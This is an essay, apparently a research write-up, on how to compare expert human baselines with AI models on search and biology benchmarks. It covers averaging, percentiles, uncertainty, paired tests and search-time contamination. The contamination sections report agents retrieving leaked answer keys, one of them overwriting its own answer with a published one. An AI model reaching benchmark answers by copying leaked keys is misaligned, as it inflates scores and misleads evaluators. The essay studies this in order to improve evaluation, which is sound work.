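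Practice questions help people learn how hard to try. The question writers for *LiveBrowseComp* each had to attempt ten BrowseComp questions, spend at least two hours on any they gave up on, and solve at least two. Someone who has done this knows that an hour without progress is normal. The same exercise would suit baseliners, but requiring two correct answers also selects for better searchers. Someone who can solve 30% of such questions has about an 85% chance of passing, compared with about 26% for someone who can solve 10%.

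Feedback on practice questions is harmless, but feedback during the test, as in Wang and colleagues' study, gives people extra attempts. The agent should then get the same number of attempts with the same feedback.

There is little direct evidence of how much these conditions change experts' scores on search tasks. Neither the Korean study nor EvoBrowseComp compared different levels of pay or tested people with and without feedback. A contributor to the forum discussion *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* expects that METR's human results would look better on long tasks with stronger incentives, but this is conjecture. Researchers could test it cheaply by offering a bonus to a random half of their baseliners and comparing the two halves' scores, blank answers and time spent.

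## Turning expert scores into one reference level

The experts' results form a table with one row per expert and one column per question. Each cell is 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one, and blank if the expert never saw the question. Blanks are common because few experts have time for a whole benchmark. The published baseline is usually a single number calculated from this table, and two sensible calculations can give very different results.

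### Averaging over people or over answers

One yeast biologist tries ten easy questions and gets nine right, while another tries 40 hard ones and gets 12 right. Their scores are 90% and 30%, so the mean of the expert means is 60%. Pooling their answers gives 21 correct out of 50, or 42%. If there are *m* experts, and expert 1 gets c₁ of n₁ questions right, expert 2 gets c₂ of n₂, and so on, the formulas are:

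- mean of expert means = (c₁/n₁ + c₂/n₂ + … + cₘ/nₘ) ÷ m
- pooled mean = (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₘ) ÷ (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₘ)

The mean of expert means gives each expert equal weight, while the pooled mean gives each answer equal weight, so experts who answer more questions have more influence on the pooled mean. The two means are equal if every expert answers the same number of questions.

Neither formula separates the difficulty of the questions from the ability of the expert who answered them. If the two biologists are equally good, either one would score 42% on all 50 questions, so 60% is far too high. If the second biologist is weaker, the first might have done well on the second's questions too, and 42% is too low for the pair. Researchers can avoid this problem by giving every expert the same questions, or reduce it by assigning questions at random.

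Evaluators can try to correct for an unbalanced problem set after testing. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a competition on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. About forty strong undergraduates and specialists formed eight teams, which had 4.5 hours for 23 problems and could use the internet but not AI. The average team solved 19%. Research-level problems made up 70% of the competition but only 40% of the full benchmark, and reweighting the results to match the benchmark raised the average to about 30%.

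Epoch AI then checked the correction on a model, o4-mini-medium. The same weighting predicted a score of 37% on the full benchmark, but the model had scored 19%. The competition's easier problems may have been unusually easy for their level. The corrected figure of 30% is therefore probably too high for people as well.

### Medians, percentiles and group scores

Researchers also use several summaries other than an average.

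| Summary | What it represents |
|---|---|
| Median | The expert in the middle of the group |
| 80th percentile | A strong member of the group, whom about one in five outscores |
| Best expert | The strongest person who happened to take part |
| Consensus answer | What the group would decide by voting or discussion |
| At least one of *k* | What the group could achieve if someone always recognised the right answer |

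The best expert's score tends to rise as the group grows, so the best of 50 biologists is a harder target than the best of five. Percentiles don't have this problem, but they are unreliable in small groups. For example, OpenAI's 80th-percentile threshold for laboratory troubleshooting depends almost entirely on the scores of one or two of the 12 experts.

The two group scores can differ widely. Suppose five biologists each answer 40% of questions correctly and independently. At least one of them is right on 1 − 0.6⁵ = 92% of questions, but a majority of three or more is right on only 32%. The group scores higher than 32% if it uses the most common answer, even without a majority, and wrong answers rarely match. When the answer is a percentage, for example, two biologists who both arrive at 18% are probably right, and at least two of the five are right on 66% of questions. But if the source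 paper also reports 31% for a similar experiment, several biologists may give that same wrong answer.

Experts' results are seldom independent, because experts tend to find the same questions hard. If eight teams had each solved 19% of the FrontierMath problems independently, together they would have solved about 81%. The actual teams together solved 35%. Researchers therefore have to count the questions that at least one expert solved, because they can't calculate that number from the average score.

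o4-mini-medium scored 22%, which was above the average team's score but below the eight teams' combined score. Epoch AI notes that the combined score gives people several attempts, while the model had one. The model result is also long out of date, since OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the benchmark's Tier 4, which was not part of the competition.

Whether models appear better or worse than experts can depend on whether the reference level is a typical expert or a group. For one multiple-choice test in its o1 system card, OpenAI (2024) gave a median expert baseline of 57% and a consensus expert baseline of 80%. OpenAI reported that every model tested beat the median and none beat the consensus.

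Even with a very large group of experts, the comparison can depend on how scores are summarized. *ALE-Bench* (Imajuku, Horie et al., 2025) compared models with contestants in programming competitions that typically attract about 1,000 people each. OpenAI's o3 averaged 1,044 points per contest, well below the human average of 1,260, but its overall rating was 1,456, above the human average of 1,414. The competition site calculates this rating to reward risky strategies, so one exceptional result can raise it a great deal. Imajuku and colleagues therefore recommend using the plain average for AI systems and checking how the results are distributed. The distribution shows that o3 was much less consistent than people, reaching 1,600 points on 5% of problems, compared with 23.8% for people.

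### ABC-Bench: an average that fits nobody

*ABC-Bench* tests agents on work that combines molecular biology with programming. In Fragment Design, the solver designs pieces of DNA that join into a given sequence, a routine job in many laboratories. In Liquid Handling Robot, the solver writes a program that makes a laboratory robot join pieces like these. The third task is dual-use, meaning that the same skill can be used for benefit or harm.

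Besides a doctorate or equivalent industry experience, the baseliners needed at least a year of molecular biology or cloning work and at least two years of Python. They were paid the $200 for up to five hours' work on a task only if they made a reasonable effort. To help enforce the ban on AI, the researchers compared submissions by hand with AI-generated answers. Before scoring, they corrected trivial mistakes such as wrong indentation and left out two incomplete submissions.

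Scores run from 0 to 1, with partial credit. The table gives the baseliners' mean, its standard error (the expected size of the chance error in that mean), and the range of the models' mean scores, each taken over ten runs. It omits models that refused at least 90% of a task's samples.

| Task | Baseliners | Baseliners' mean | Models' mean scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragment Design | 12 | 0.33 ± 0.12 | 0.70 to 1.00 |
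| Liquid Handling Robot | 9 | 0.20 ± 0.09 | 0.51 to 1.00 |
| Dual-use task | 13 | 0.22 ± 0.07 | 0.39 to 0.78 |

The model scores exclude refusals, which matters for some models. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, has a perfect score on Fragment Design but refused more than half of the samples.

*ABC-Bench* acknowledges that its coding format may have held the experts back. A biologist would normally do Fragment Design with a dedicated DNA design tool or by hand, and several submissions contained programming errors despite the Python requirement. The researchers suggest letting future experts use their usual tools, even if the agents' tools differ. They also suspect that feedback after the first task would have raised scores on the later ones, because some experts might have spent less time on background research and more on checking their work.

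The 12 individual Fragment Design scores are not in the paper, but its other figures are enough to reconstruct them approximately. *ABC-Bench* gives each model's percentile among the experts:

- Models that scored between 0.70 and 0.75 were at the 58th percentile, which is 7 out of 12. Seven experts therefore scored below 0.70.
- A model that scored 0.76 was at the 92nd percentile, which is 11 out of 12. Four more experts therefore scored about 0.75.
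- A model with a perfect 1.00 was also at the 92nd percentile, so the remaining expert must have scored 1.0 as well.

The top five experts scored about 4.0 points in total. A mean of 0.33 across all 12 experts also implies a total of about 4.0, so the other seven scored almost nothing. Seven scores of 0, four of 0.75 and one of 1.0 would give the published mean of 0.33 and standard error of 0.12. This is an inference from rounded figures, but it is hard to find a very different set of scores that fits.

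If the reconstruction is right, no expert scored near the mean of 0.33. Five of the 12 got most or all of the task right, and seven got almost none of it right. Some of the seven may have understood the biology but failed at the programming, in which case their zeros are poor evidence of how well biologists design DNA.

The median is then zero. *ABC-Bench* reports that all tested models outperformed the median baseliner, but on this task that required only a score above zero. The percentiles are much stronger evidence. Even the weakest models beat seven of the 12 experts, and five of the eight models beat 11.

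The median is also sensitive to a few scores here. If two of the seven unsuccessful biologists had scored 0.75, the median would have jumped from 0 to 0.75, while the mean would have risen only from 0.33 to 0.46. The mean is still very uncertain, however. With 12 people, its 95% interval extends about 2.2 standard errors in each direction, from roughly 0.07 to 0.60. These limits are approximate because the method works best for scores that cluster around their average, and these don't. All the models scored above the interval, so their lead over the mean is probably not due to chance, though it could be partly due to the coding format.

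### DiagnosticIQ: different verdicts from the same nine people

*DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tests models on the maintenance of industrial equipment such as boilers and air-conditioning units. A typical question lists sensor readings and asks which of four explanations fits them best. Nine engineering practitioners answered the same 40 questions without outside resources and got 27, 22, 22, 19, 17, 16, 15, 14 and 10 right. The paper also reports how 29 models did on the same questions.

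| Reference level | Score | Models that did better |
|---|---|---|
| Worst practitioner | 25% | All 29, counting ties |
| Mean | 45% | 21 |
| Best practitioner | 67.5% | 7 |

A company could therefore announce that every model, most models or only a quarter of them had reached the human level. Mirza and colleagues leave the same choice open in ChemBench by comparing models with the worst, average and best chemist. Some of these differences could also be due to chance, because there were only 40 questions. After a correction for the number of models tested, six were significantly better than the human mean, and none was significantly better than the best practitioner.

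The worst practitioner's score of 25% is useless as a reference level here, because random guessing among four options would average the same. The median was 42.5%, close to the mean. For 28 questions (70%), at least one of the nine practitioners was right. If their errors had been independent, that figure would have been above 99%.

All nine practitioners missed the same 12 of the 40 questions. If they had guessed at random, all nine would have missed a given question about 7.5% of the time, or about three questions in total. The higher number suggests that many practitioners chose the same tempting wrong option, or that some answers in the key are debatable. The people who wrote the underlying maintenance rules had rated all 12 questions as entry-level. De Silva and colleagues conclude that the questions need specialist knowledge, and the best model answered ten of them correctly. But they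 also observe that the questions most models got right tend to have answers that share vocabulary with the sensor readings. Asking a few certified specialists to answer the 12 questions without seeing the key would show whether the key is right.

Self-reported experience predicted performance poorly. The highest-scoring practitioner claimed only "basic familiarity" with such equipment, and the four who said they worked with air-handling units or chillers averaged 41.9%, slightly below the group average. De Silva and colleagues therefore claim only that leading models outperform working practitioners like these nine, not that the models match certified fault-detection specialists.

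### Too few experts and too few questions

Chance error in a baseline comes mainly from which experts took the test and which questions they answered.

The standard error from the choice of experts is the standard deviation of their scores divided by the square root of the number of experts. The nine practitioners' scores had a standard deviation of 12.7 percentage points, so the standard error is 12.7 ÷ √9 = 4.2 points. The 95% interval for the average score of similar practitioners on these 40 questions is about 35% to 55%.

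The error from the choice of questions works the same way, with questions in place of people. Twelve questions had no correct answers and 19 had at least six out of nine, so difficulty varied a great deal. From those counts, the standard deviation of the questions' success rates was probably about 38 points, which gives a standard error of 38 ÷ √40, or 6 points. The standard errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

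standard error ≈ √(4.2² + 6²) ≈ 7.3 points

The interval for similar practitioners on similar questions is therefore nearer 30% to 60%. Recruiting nine more people would reduce the standard error only to about 6.7 points, while adding 40 more questions would reduce it to about 6.0, so the shortage of questions matters more here than the shortage of experts. In Fragment Design, the shortage of experts matters more, because the 12 experts differ greatly on what is essentially one task.

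A large number of questions can also be misleading if many are near-copies. De Silva and colleagues generated 5,180 of their questions from 118 maintenance rules, about 44 per rule. A model that recognises a rule tends to get most of the questions from that rule right. The usual correction divides the number of questions by 1 + (*b* − 1) × *r*, where *b* is the number of questions per rule and *r* is the correlation between answers to questions from the same rule. De Silva and colleagues put *r* at about 0.9, which makes the 5,180 questions equivalent to about 130 independent ones.

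That estimate may be too pessimistic. When they calculated intervals directly from the models' scores on each rule, the intervals were 3.2 times as wide as those that treat every question as independent. Since width shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, this implies about 500 independent questions, though both estimates are far below the full 5,180. The same problem arises if a benchmark asks ten questions about one yeast paper, because a biologist may get all ten right or all ten wrong depending on whether they find the paper.

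Researchers sometimes keep recruiting until the results stabilise. In *PICON*, Kim, Im and colleagues (2026) tested how consistently people and AI characters answer questions about themselves. They recruited people in about five rounds until the averages stabilised, ending with 63. This is better than stopping at a convenient number, but an average can stay steady for a round or two by luck. It would be safer to recruit until the standard error reaches a target set in advance.

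Readers cannot check any of this without the basic figures. Under the reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, reports should include human performance statistics as well as the models' typical scores, their uncertainty and the number of runs. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three AI companies' reports from spring 2025 with that standard and found that the reports included many of these details inconsistently. Publishing the anonymised table of experts and questions would take little extra work and would let readers calculate whichever summary they need.

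### Comparing answers to the same questions

Testing the experts and the agent on the same questions can remove a good deal of the chance error. Here are invented results for a biologist and an agent on the same 100 questions:

| | Biologist right | Biologist wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agent right | 45 | 14 |
| Agent wrong | 4 | 37 |

The agent scores 59% and the biologist 49%. If they had taken two different tests of 100 questions each, the standard error of the ten-point gap would be about 7 points. The 95% interval would run from −4 to 24 points, so the agent's lead could easily be luck, for example because one test happened to be easier.

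A shared test allows what statisticians call a paired comparison. Both sides were right or both were wrong on 82 of the 100 questions, so the agent's lead comes entirely from the other 18, of which it got 14 right. The standard error is now √((0.14 + 0.04 − 0.10²) ÷ 100), or 4.1 points. The interval runs from about 2 to 18 points, so the lead is probably real.

In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) calculated the benefit of pairing for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Two models that each solve about half of the problems have to differ by 11 points for a significant result without pairing, and by about 8 points with it. Because models also give different answers to the same question on different runs, averaging several runs per question as well as pairing reduces the required difference to between 2 and 4 points.

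A person can't repeat a question in this way because, as Wang points out, people can't completely forget their earlier thoughts. The closest substitute is to have several experts answer each question, which reduces the effect of one person's slip or lucky guess but also averages over real differences between the experts.

Researchers can use the same reasoning to decide how many questions they need. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap at the usual 5% significance level, the number of shared questions should be about

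7.85 × (share of questions on which the two sides differ − gap²) ÷ gap²

With the shares in the table, detecting a ten-point gap requires about 130 questions. Detecting a five-point gap requires about 560 if the same 18% of answers differ. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) tested a similar calculation on three pairs of models with gaps of 6.3 to 10.1 points. With the recommended number of questions, 79.6% to 82.7% of trials detected the gap, close to the intended 80%.

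Most human baselines use far fewer questions. In the FrontierMath competition, each of the 23 problems was worth 4.3 percentage points, so the model's three-point lead over the average team was less than one problem.

Pairing probably helps less when comparing people with models than when comparing two models. It works best when both sides find the same questions hard, as models trained on similar data usually do. People and models can find very different questions hard. In DiagnosticIQ, the best model correctly answered 10 of the 12 questions that all nine practitioners got wrong. Pairing also doesn't make up for having too few experts. The interval of 2 to 18 points applies to only one biologist, and one of her colleagues might have beaten the agent.

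### Spread as well as the average

Two groups of biologists can both average 45% even if their scores are spread very differently. Everyone in one group might score between 40% and 50%, while half of the other group score 10% and half score 80%. An employer who hires one person at random takes a much bigger risk with the second group. The same risk applies to agents, because a user usually gets the result of one run, not the average of ten.

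*Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (Perrett, Elliott and colleagues, 2026) directly compared the spread of expert and model work. It used a 2016 statistics competition in which each entrant wrote one program to analyse 7,700 datasets and estimate how much a treatment had changed an outcome. The organisers had simulated the outcomes, so they knew the true answers. Teams of statisticians with doctorates had made nine entries without seeing the data. Perrett and colleagues gave the original instructions to OpenAI's ChatGPT Codex 5.2 and collected 20 programs.

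Three of the 20 programs didn't run. Eight had errors comparable to those of mid-ranked human entries, and none matched the best human entries. Five failed badly, with typical errors from about three to more than 200 billion standard deviations of the outcome. For scale, statisticians usually call a treatment effect of 0.8 standard deviations large. The human entries' errors differed by only about 0.03 standard deviations.

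No single average can summarise results like these. The mean error of the 17 programs that ran is about 19 billion standard deviations, which isn't close to the error of any of them. The median error isn't extreme, so reporting it alone would hide the five programs that were catastrophically wrong. It is more informative to report that eight of the 20 attempts either didn't run or were catastrophically wrong. That 40% failure rate is still uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 19% to 64%.

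Perrett and colleagues argue that reliability is part of expertise, so a model that is sometimes excellent and sometimes disastrous isn't working at an expert's level. The argument is reasonable, but their comparison makes people look more consistent than they are. A team of statisticians whose program went badly wrong in its own trials could fix it or decide not to enter the competition, whereas every program the model wrote counted. The spread among humans also comes from different teams each submitting their preferred method, while the model's spread comes from repeated attempts by one system. Nobody knows how much one team's work would vary over 20 fresh attempts. OpenAI has since released stronger models, so the failure rate may also be out of date.

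The consequences also depend on whether anyone checks the work. A statistician would immediately notice that an estimate in the billions was absurd, but might well accept one that was off by a few tenths of a standard deviation.

*ABC-Bench* contains a milder example. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 0.51 on the robot task, with a standard error of 0.14 over ten runs. That implies a standard deviation of about 0.44, close to the largest possible on a scale from 0 to 1, so most runs must have scored near 0 or near 1. A laboratory could run such an agent several times and keep a program that works in the robot's simulator, which it couldn't do if the agent averaged 0.51 by writing programs that were all half right.

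## Comparing experts and models when both can search

When both sides can search, a solver can get a question right in two ways. She can find the source and read it correctly, or she can miss the source and still answer correctly from memory, by reasoning or by luck. Let *r* be the chance of finding the source, *c* the chance of answering correctly from it, and *g* the chance of answering correctly without it. Open-book accuracy is then:

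*A* = *r* × *c* + (1 − *r*) × *g*

In this invented example, yeast biologists and two agents reach the same total by different routes.

| | Finds the source (*r*) | Right with the source (*c*) | Right without it (*g*) | Total (*A*) | Total if *g* were zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists | 70% | 80% | 10% | 59% | 56% |
| Agent with a good memory | 40% | 95% | 35% | 59% | 38% |
| Agent that searches well | 90% | 64% | 14% | 59% | 58% |

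The last column shows roughly what each would score on papers published last week, which none of them could remember. The agent with the good memory loses 21 points, while the other two hardly change. Finding the source raises the chance of a right answer from *g* to *c*, so a better search engine that raised *r* by ten points would add seven points to the biologists' score but only five to the score of the agent that already searches well. That agent would gain more from reading charts more accurately.

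### What models already know

Models can have a high *g* because their training data covers far more text than any person could read. *LiveBrowseComp* reports that one model, without tools, correctly answered 44.5% of the questions in the older BrowseComp benchmark in at least one of four attempts. This model and a second one are a real example of equal totals with different parts.

| | MiniMax M2.5 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
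|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp without tools, best of four attempts | 44.5% | 20.4% |
| BrowseComp with search, average attempt | 60.4% | 61.4% |
| LiveBrowseComp with search, average attempt | 28.0% | 38.3% |

The two models look equally good on BrowseComp, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored ten points higher than the other model on LiveBrowseComp, whose questions are about recent events. No model could answer even 2% of those questions from memory.

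A high *g* also distorts comparisons with people. People solved about 30% of the questions on both BrowseComp and LiveBrowseComp, while the 11 models scored 14 to 36 points lower on LiveBrowseComp, which uses more recent questions. GPT-5.4 led people by 42 points on BrowseComp (72.1% to 30%) but by only 12 points on LiveBrowseComp (43.2% to 31%). Memory probably explains most of the difference, although BrowseComp answers may also have leaked onto the web.

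Closed-book accuracy can greatly overestimate *g*. *LiveBrowseComp* tested six models with a search tool for a fixed library of documents, after removing every document that supported the right answer. The models averaged 26.1% without search and 6.2% with it. They often gave up answers that they would have got right from memory. The library still contained documents similar enough to mislead the models, so an ordinary failed search may reduce accuracy less.

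Knowledge can also raise *r*, because a solver who already suspects the answer knows what to search for. More than half of the models' queries came from ideas in their own reasoning rather than from pages they had retrieved. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) found that GPT-5 and GPT-OSS opened more web pages for questions about events after their training data ended. A model may therefore have more trouble finding sources in an unfamiliar field, even with the same search engine.

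"Finding the source" needs a definition too. When supporting evidence appeared in the search results, four models used it within the next three steps only 25% to 32% of the time. If finding means that the right page appeared in the results, these models have a high *r* and a low *c*. If it means that the model picked the page out of the results, *r* is much lower and *c* is higher.

### MADQA: equal scores on different questions

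MADQA, the benchmark in *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?*, tests people and agents on 800 PDFs totaling 18,619 pages, including tax filings, court papers and menus. One question asks for the total surplus from building permits in Minnesota from 2014 to 2019. No single document covers the whole period, so the solver has to find two annual reports and add up the figures.

On a benchmark built by Borchmann, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2026), people answered all 500 questions in the test set using the same keyword search engine as the agents. The software recorded every query they made and page they viewed. The people scored 82.2%, the same as the best agent, which ran Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers told a machine-learning conference that the best agents can now match human accuracy on such tasks.

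The choice of questions probably favoured people. The researchers ran 16 models on a pool of 2,250 questions and reserved a fifth of the test set for questions that at most a tenth of the models had solved. They did not select any questions because people found them hard. The agent might well have done better than the people on a random sample from the pool.

People and the agent solved nearly the same number of questions, but often different ones. People solved 54 that the agent missed, and the agent solved 53 that people missed. People missed 86 in all, so neither solved the remaining 33.

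| | People right | People wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agent right | 360 | 53 |
| Agent wrong | 54 | 33 |

These counts put people at 82.8%. The published score is slightly lower, probably because it includes a correction for errors by the automatic grader.

Cohen's kappa measures how far two sets of results agree beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

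A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less than chance. People and the agent were both right or both wrong on 393 of the 500 questions (78.6%), but two solvers with these scores would agree on 71.4% of questions even if their successes were unrelated. Kappa is therefore (0.786 − 0.714) ÷ (1 − 0.714), or about 0.25, close to the published 0.24. *Measuring the State of Open Science in Transportation Using Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual scale, on which values from 0.21 to 0.40 count as "fair" agreement and 0.41 to 0.60 as "moderate". Pairs of models with similar accuracy reached about 0.43 on MADQA.

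The low kappa suggests that people and models find different questions hard, but some of the disagreement may come from differences among people. For example, one person might overlook a footnote that a colleague would notice. Testing a second group of people on the same questions would show how well people agree with each other.

People, the agent or both solved 467 of the 500 questions, or about 93%. If their errors had been unrelated, the figure would have been 97%, so some questions were hard for both. A company that used both would get 93% only if someone could pick the right answer whenever exactly one of them had it. Choosing at random on those 107 questions would yield about 83%, hardly better than either alone. Checking the pages each side cited should work much better.

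On questions that required several pages of the same document, people scored 79.6% and the agent scored 66.8%. They scored about the same on questions that required several documents, so the agent made up the difference on questions with a single source page. Memory can't explain much of the agents' success, because six models that had to guess without seeing any documents got only 9% to 15% right. About three points of that came from luck on questions with only two possible answers.

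The most striking difference came after the first query, when people had answered about 50% of the questions correctly and the agent about 12%. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* treats this as a sign of weak planning. But the first query found the right document about 80% of the time for people and about 70% for the agent, a much smaller gap. The agent apparently often had the right document but kept searching before it answered. The 12% therefore probably understates how well it could do if told it had only one query.

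### People read worse while they search

People scored 99.4% when researchers gave them the right pages (oracle retrieval). This figure may not be the right value for *c*, but if it is, and *g* is close to zero, a total of 82.2% implies that people found the source about 83% of the time.

The records of people's searches contradict this. People missed the right document on 2.2% of questions, and found the document but not the right page on another 4.6%. On a further 9.4%, they found the right page but still answered incorrectly. When they reached the right page, they answered correctly about 90% of the time, well below the 99.4% they achieved when they didn't have to search.

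Some of the mistakes were simple slips. One person who was asked which types of trousers a company did not allow found the dress code but listed the permitted ones. Someone who has spent several minutes searching may be relieved to have found the right page and copy the first plausible answer, whereas someone who was given the page can concentrate on the question.

*Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* attributes the gap between 82.2% and 99.4% to retrieval difficulties. For people, retrieval seems to explain only about half the gap, since they lost more points by misreading than by missing the page. The 9.4% figure for misreading is somewhat too high, because it includes people who found only some of the pages they needed. For example, one person found a patient's sodium level but not the separate page with the normal range.

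The formula is still correct if *c* means accuracy on the questions whose source the solver found. It gives wrong results when researchers measure *c* with oracle retrieval, or *g* in a closed-book test, and assume that the same values apply during a search. Oracle retrieval still shows how much difficulty would remain if search were perfect. On MADQA almost none would remain for people, but on OfficeQA Pro annotators given the right pages still got about half the answers wrong. MADQA's main results include an oracle score only for people, so they don't show how much the agent would gain from having the right pages.

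### Separating the value of tools from the gap in skill

Testing both sides with and without search shows how much of a lead comes from the tools. Here are invented results for 100 yeast questions:

| | Without search | With search | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists | 10% | 45% | 35 points |
| Agent | 35% | 62% | 27 points |
| Agent's lead | 25 points | 17 points | |

The agent with search outscores the biologists without it by 52 points. Letting the biologists search too cuts that lead by two-thirds, to 17 points.

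The remaining 17 points don't measure skill at searching, because the agent also knew more to begin with. Search gave the biologists more additional correct answers, but they had also missed more questions without it. As a share of the questions missed, the agent gained slightly more, with 27 of 65 (42%) compared with the biologists' 35 of 90 (39%). Both measures are net figures, because a search can also make a solver drop a correct answer, as happened to some clinicians in McDuff and colleagues' study.

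Looking only at the questions that neither side could answer without search gives a clearer comparison. Suppose there are 60 such questions, and with search the biologists solve 24 and the agent 27. The agent then leads 45% to 40%, and most of its 17-point lead on the full test comes from knowledge it already had. That knowledge helps a laboratory with questions about well-known strains, but a laboratory that works on newly published results should expect a lead closer to five points.

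Different experts should answer each question under the two conditions, because an expert can't forget her first attempt. Researchers can run the same agent under both conditions, provided that it keeps no record of the first run.

### LABBench2: only the models' half

LABBench2 has results for models with and without tools but no human baseline. Laurent and colleagues plot both sets of scores in a bar chart and report that web search and code execution helped substantially with questions about research papers, patents and clinical trials. The tools also helped with papers' supplementary files, but scores there stayed well below those for the main text, perhaps because the files come in so many formats. On tasks with DNA and protein sequences, the tools narrowed the gap between weak and strong models, probably because any of them could run code to do the exact calculations. Even with tools,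 models struggled with figures and specialist databases. ChemBench's literature-search agent had similar trouble with database facts.

The human scores from the original LAB-Bench can't serve as a baseline for LABBench2, because most of the questions are new and solvers now have to write an answer instead of choosing from a list. An expert's score on the old multiple-choice questions would overstate how well she does without options. LABBench2 therefore shows where tools help models, but not whether a biologist with the same tools would do better.

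The benchmark does include a good way to separate finding information from reading it. It asks 101 questions about figures and 100 about tables, each in three versions: the model gets the figure or table itself, the whole paper, or only the question. Scores fell from each version to the next. Laurent and colleagues conclude that models read figures and especially tables impressively well when given them directly, but still struggle to find the right paper and locate the figure in it.

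The same three versions would work for experts. Suppose a biologist scores 80% with the figure, 70% with the paper and 35% when she has to search for the paper. Having to locate the figure within the paper lowers her score by ten points. If she can't guess any answers, she finds the right paper about half the time (35 ÷ 70). If she also reads less carefully after a search, as people did on MADQA, she must find it more often than that.

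### Published answers found during the test

On the open web, a solver may find the answer key instead of the source. Researchers call this search-time contamination. If she finds and copies the published answer to a share *L* of the questions, and would otherwise have answered those questions as well as the rest, her score rises by about:

*L* × (1 − *A*)

Here *A* is her score without the leaks. If 3% of the answers leak, a solver who would have scored 20% gains 2.4 points, while one who would have scored 90% gains only 0.3. Leaks therefore inflate scores most on difficult tests.

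In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) tested three agents from the search company Perplexity on three public benchmarks. For about 3% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of academic knowledge, the agents retrieved a copy of the test with its answers from Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets. The rate was about 1% on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, and 2% to 4% on GPQA, a graduate-level science test. In one case, an agent replaced its own answer with the published one after seeing that they differed.

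When Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15%, which lowers the overall score on Humanity's Last Exam by half a point at most. Search raised scores far more than the leaks did, since it roughly tripled one agent's score on this test.

The 3% figure is probably too low, because the check caught only Hugging Face addresses that contained the benchmark's name. Han and colleagues also restricted the search to pages published before each benchmark's release, which lowered scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA. This date filter may have removed other copies of the answers, but also legitimate new sources. It was also imperfect, because some pages have no date.

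A later study checked what the retrieved pages actually contained. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, ran an agent called Tongyi DeepResearch on six medical benchmarks and distinguished three kinds of leak:

- The search results include a link to a site that hosts benchmarks or exam questions.
- A page contains the wording of the question but not the answer.
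- A page contains both the question and the answer.

Only the last kind consistently helped. Its frequency ranged from about 1% of questions on MedXpertQA, a recent benchmark, to 24% on MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical entrance exam questions. On MedMCQA, the agent's accuracy rose from 19% just before it found a leaked answer to 79% just after. That jump is exaggerated because the agent often hadn't answered yet at the earlier point, which the researchers counted as wrong.

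Their headline figure, that leaks raise scores by up to 4%, is weaker evidence. It appears to come from 149 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, where the agent scored 24.8% overall and 20.8% on the questions without suspicious links. But the agent saw a page with both the question and the answer for only three of the 149, which can explain at most two of the four points. The questions without suspicious links may simply have been harder. On MedQA, a set of US medical licensing questions, scores were higher on the questions without suspicious links than overall.

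Wang, Zhang and colleagues also checked three commercial agents on 100 MedQA questions. Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of them, Step Deep Research for nine and Valyu for none. Gemini scored 97% without search and 99% with it. The formula predicts a rise of 1.8 points, so even a 60% leak rate made little difference to an agent that already answered nearly every question correctly.

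Rerunning the affected questions with the leaks blocked gives better evidence than comparing different groups of questions. Anthropic did this for Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, after an improved check found 11 answers that the model had reached in unintended ways. With the leaks blocked, the model still answered eight of the 11 questions correctly, and its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Marking all 11 as wrong would have penalised the model for eight questions it could solve without the leaks.

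Researchers also need to decide what counts as a leak. Valyu seems to search curated sources such as PubMed, which may be why it found no leaked MedQA answers. Its leak rate was 78% on PubMedQA, a benchmark made from PubMed articles, but finding the original article is often the task in a search benchmark. A biologist has done the task if she opens the one paper that contains the answer to the yeast question, but not if she opens a spreadsheet that lists the question next to "18%".

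Experts can also come across leaked answers, especially to exam questions, which circulate on study sites such as Quizlet and Chegg. But experts usually take a new benchmark before its release, when no copies exist, while models released a year later take it after copies have spread. Leaks then give the models an advantage that grows over time.

### A web that changes between runs

The web can change in other ways between the experts' test and the agent's. A journal may move the yeast paper behind a paywall, or a search engine may start ranking a review article above it. Han and colleagues asked for several copies of Humanity's Last Exam to be removed from the web, so anyone who repeats their experiment may find fewer leaks.

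LiveBrowseComp excludes questions whose answers could change, such as those about box-office totals or league standings, and keeps archived copies of the benchmark. The questions can still become easier for new models, because the "recent" events they cover may be in those models' training data by next year. People will probably still solve about 31% of the questions then, so the human score can remain accurate while the comparison with models becomes less informative.

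Blocking websites reduces leaks but can give experts and agents access to different sources. Hugging Face hosts research data and documentation as well as copies of benchmarks. If only the agent loses access to it, an expert may find a legitimate source there that the agent can't open. The same block list should therefore apply to both. No single list will block every leak, so Han and colleagues recommend combining several filters with checks of the agents' logs. They found that some people who re-uploaded benchmarks had removed the canary strings, marker texts that help AI developers keep a benchmark out of their training data.

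Agents may also be unable to read a site that nobody has blocked. Han and colleagues found that the search tools of Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's models almost never returned Hugging Face pages, possibly because the tools couldn't read the site's dataset previews. This protected those agents from one source of leaks but would put them at a disadvantage on a question that requires a dataset from the site.

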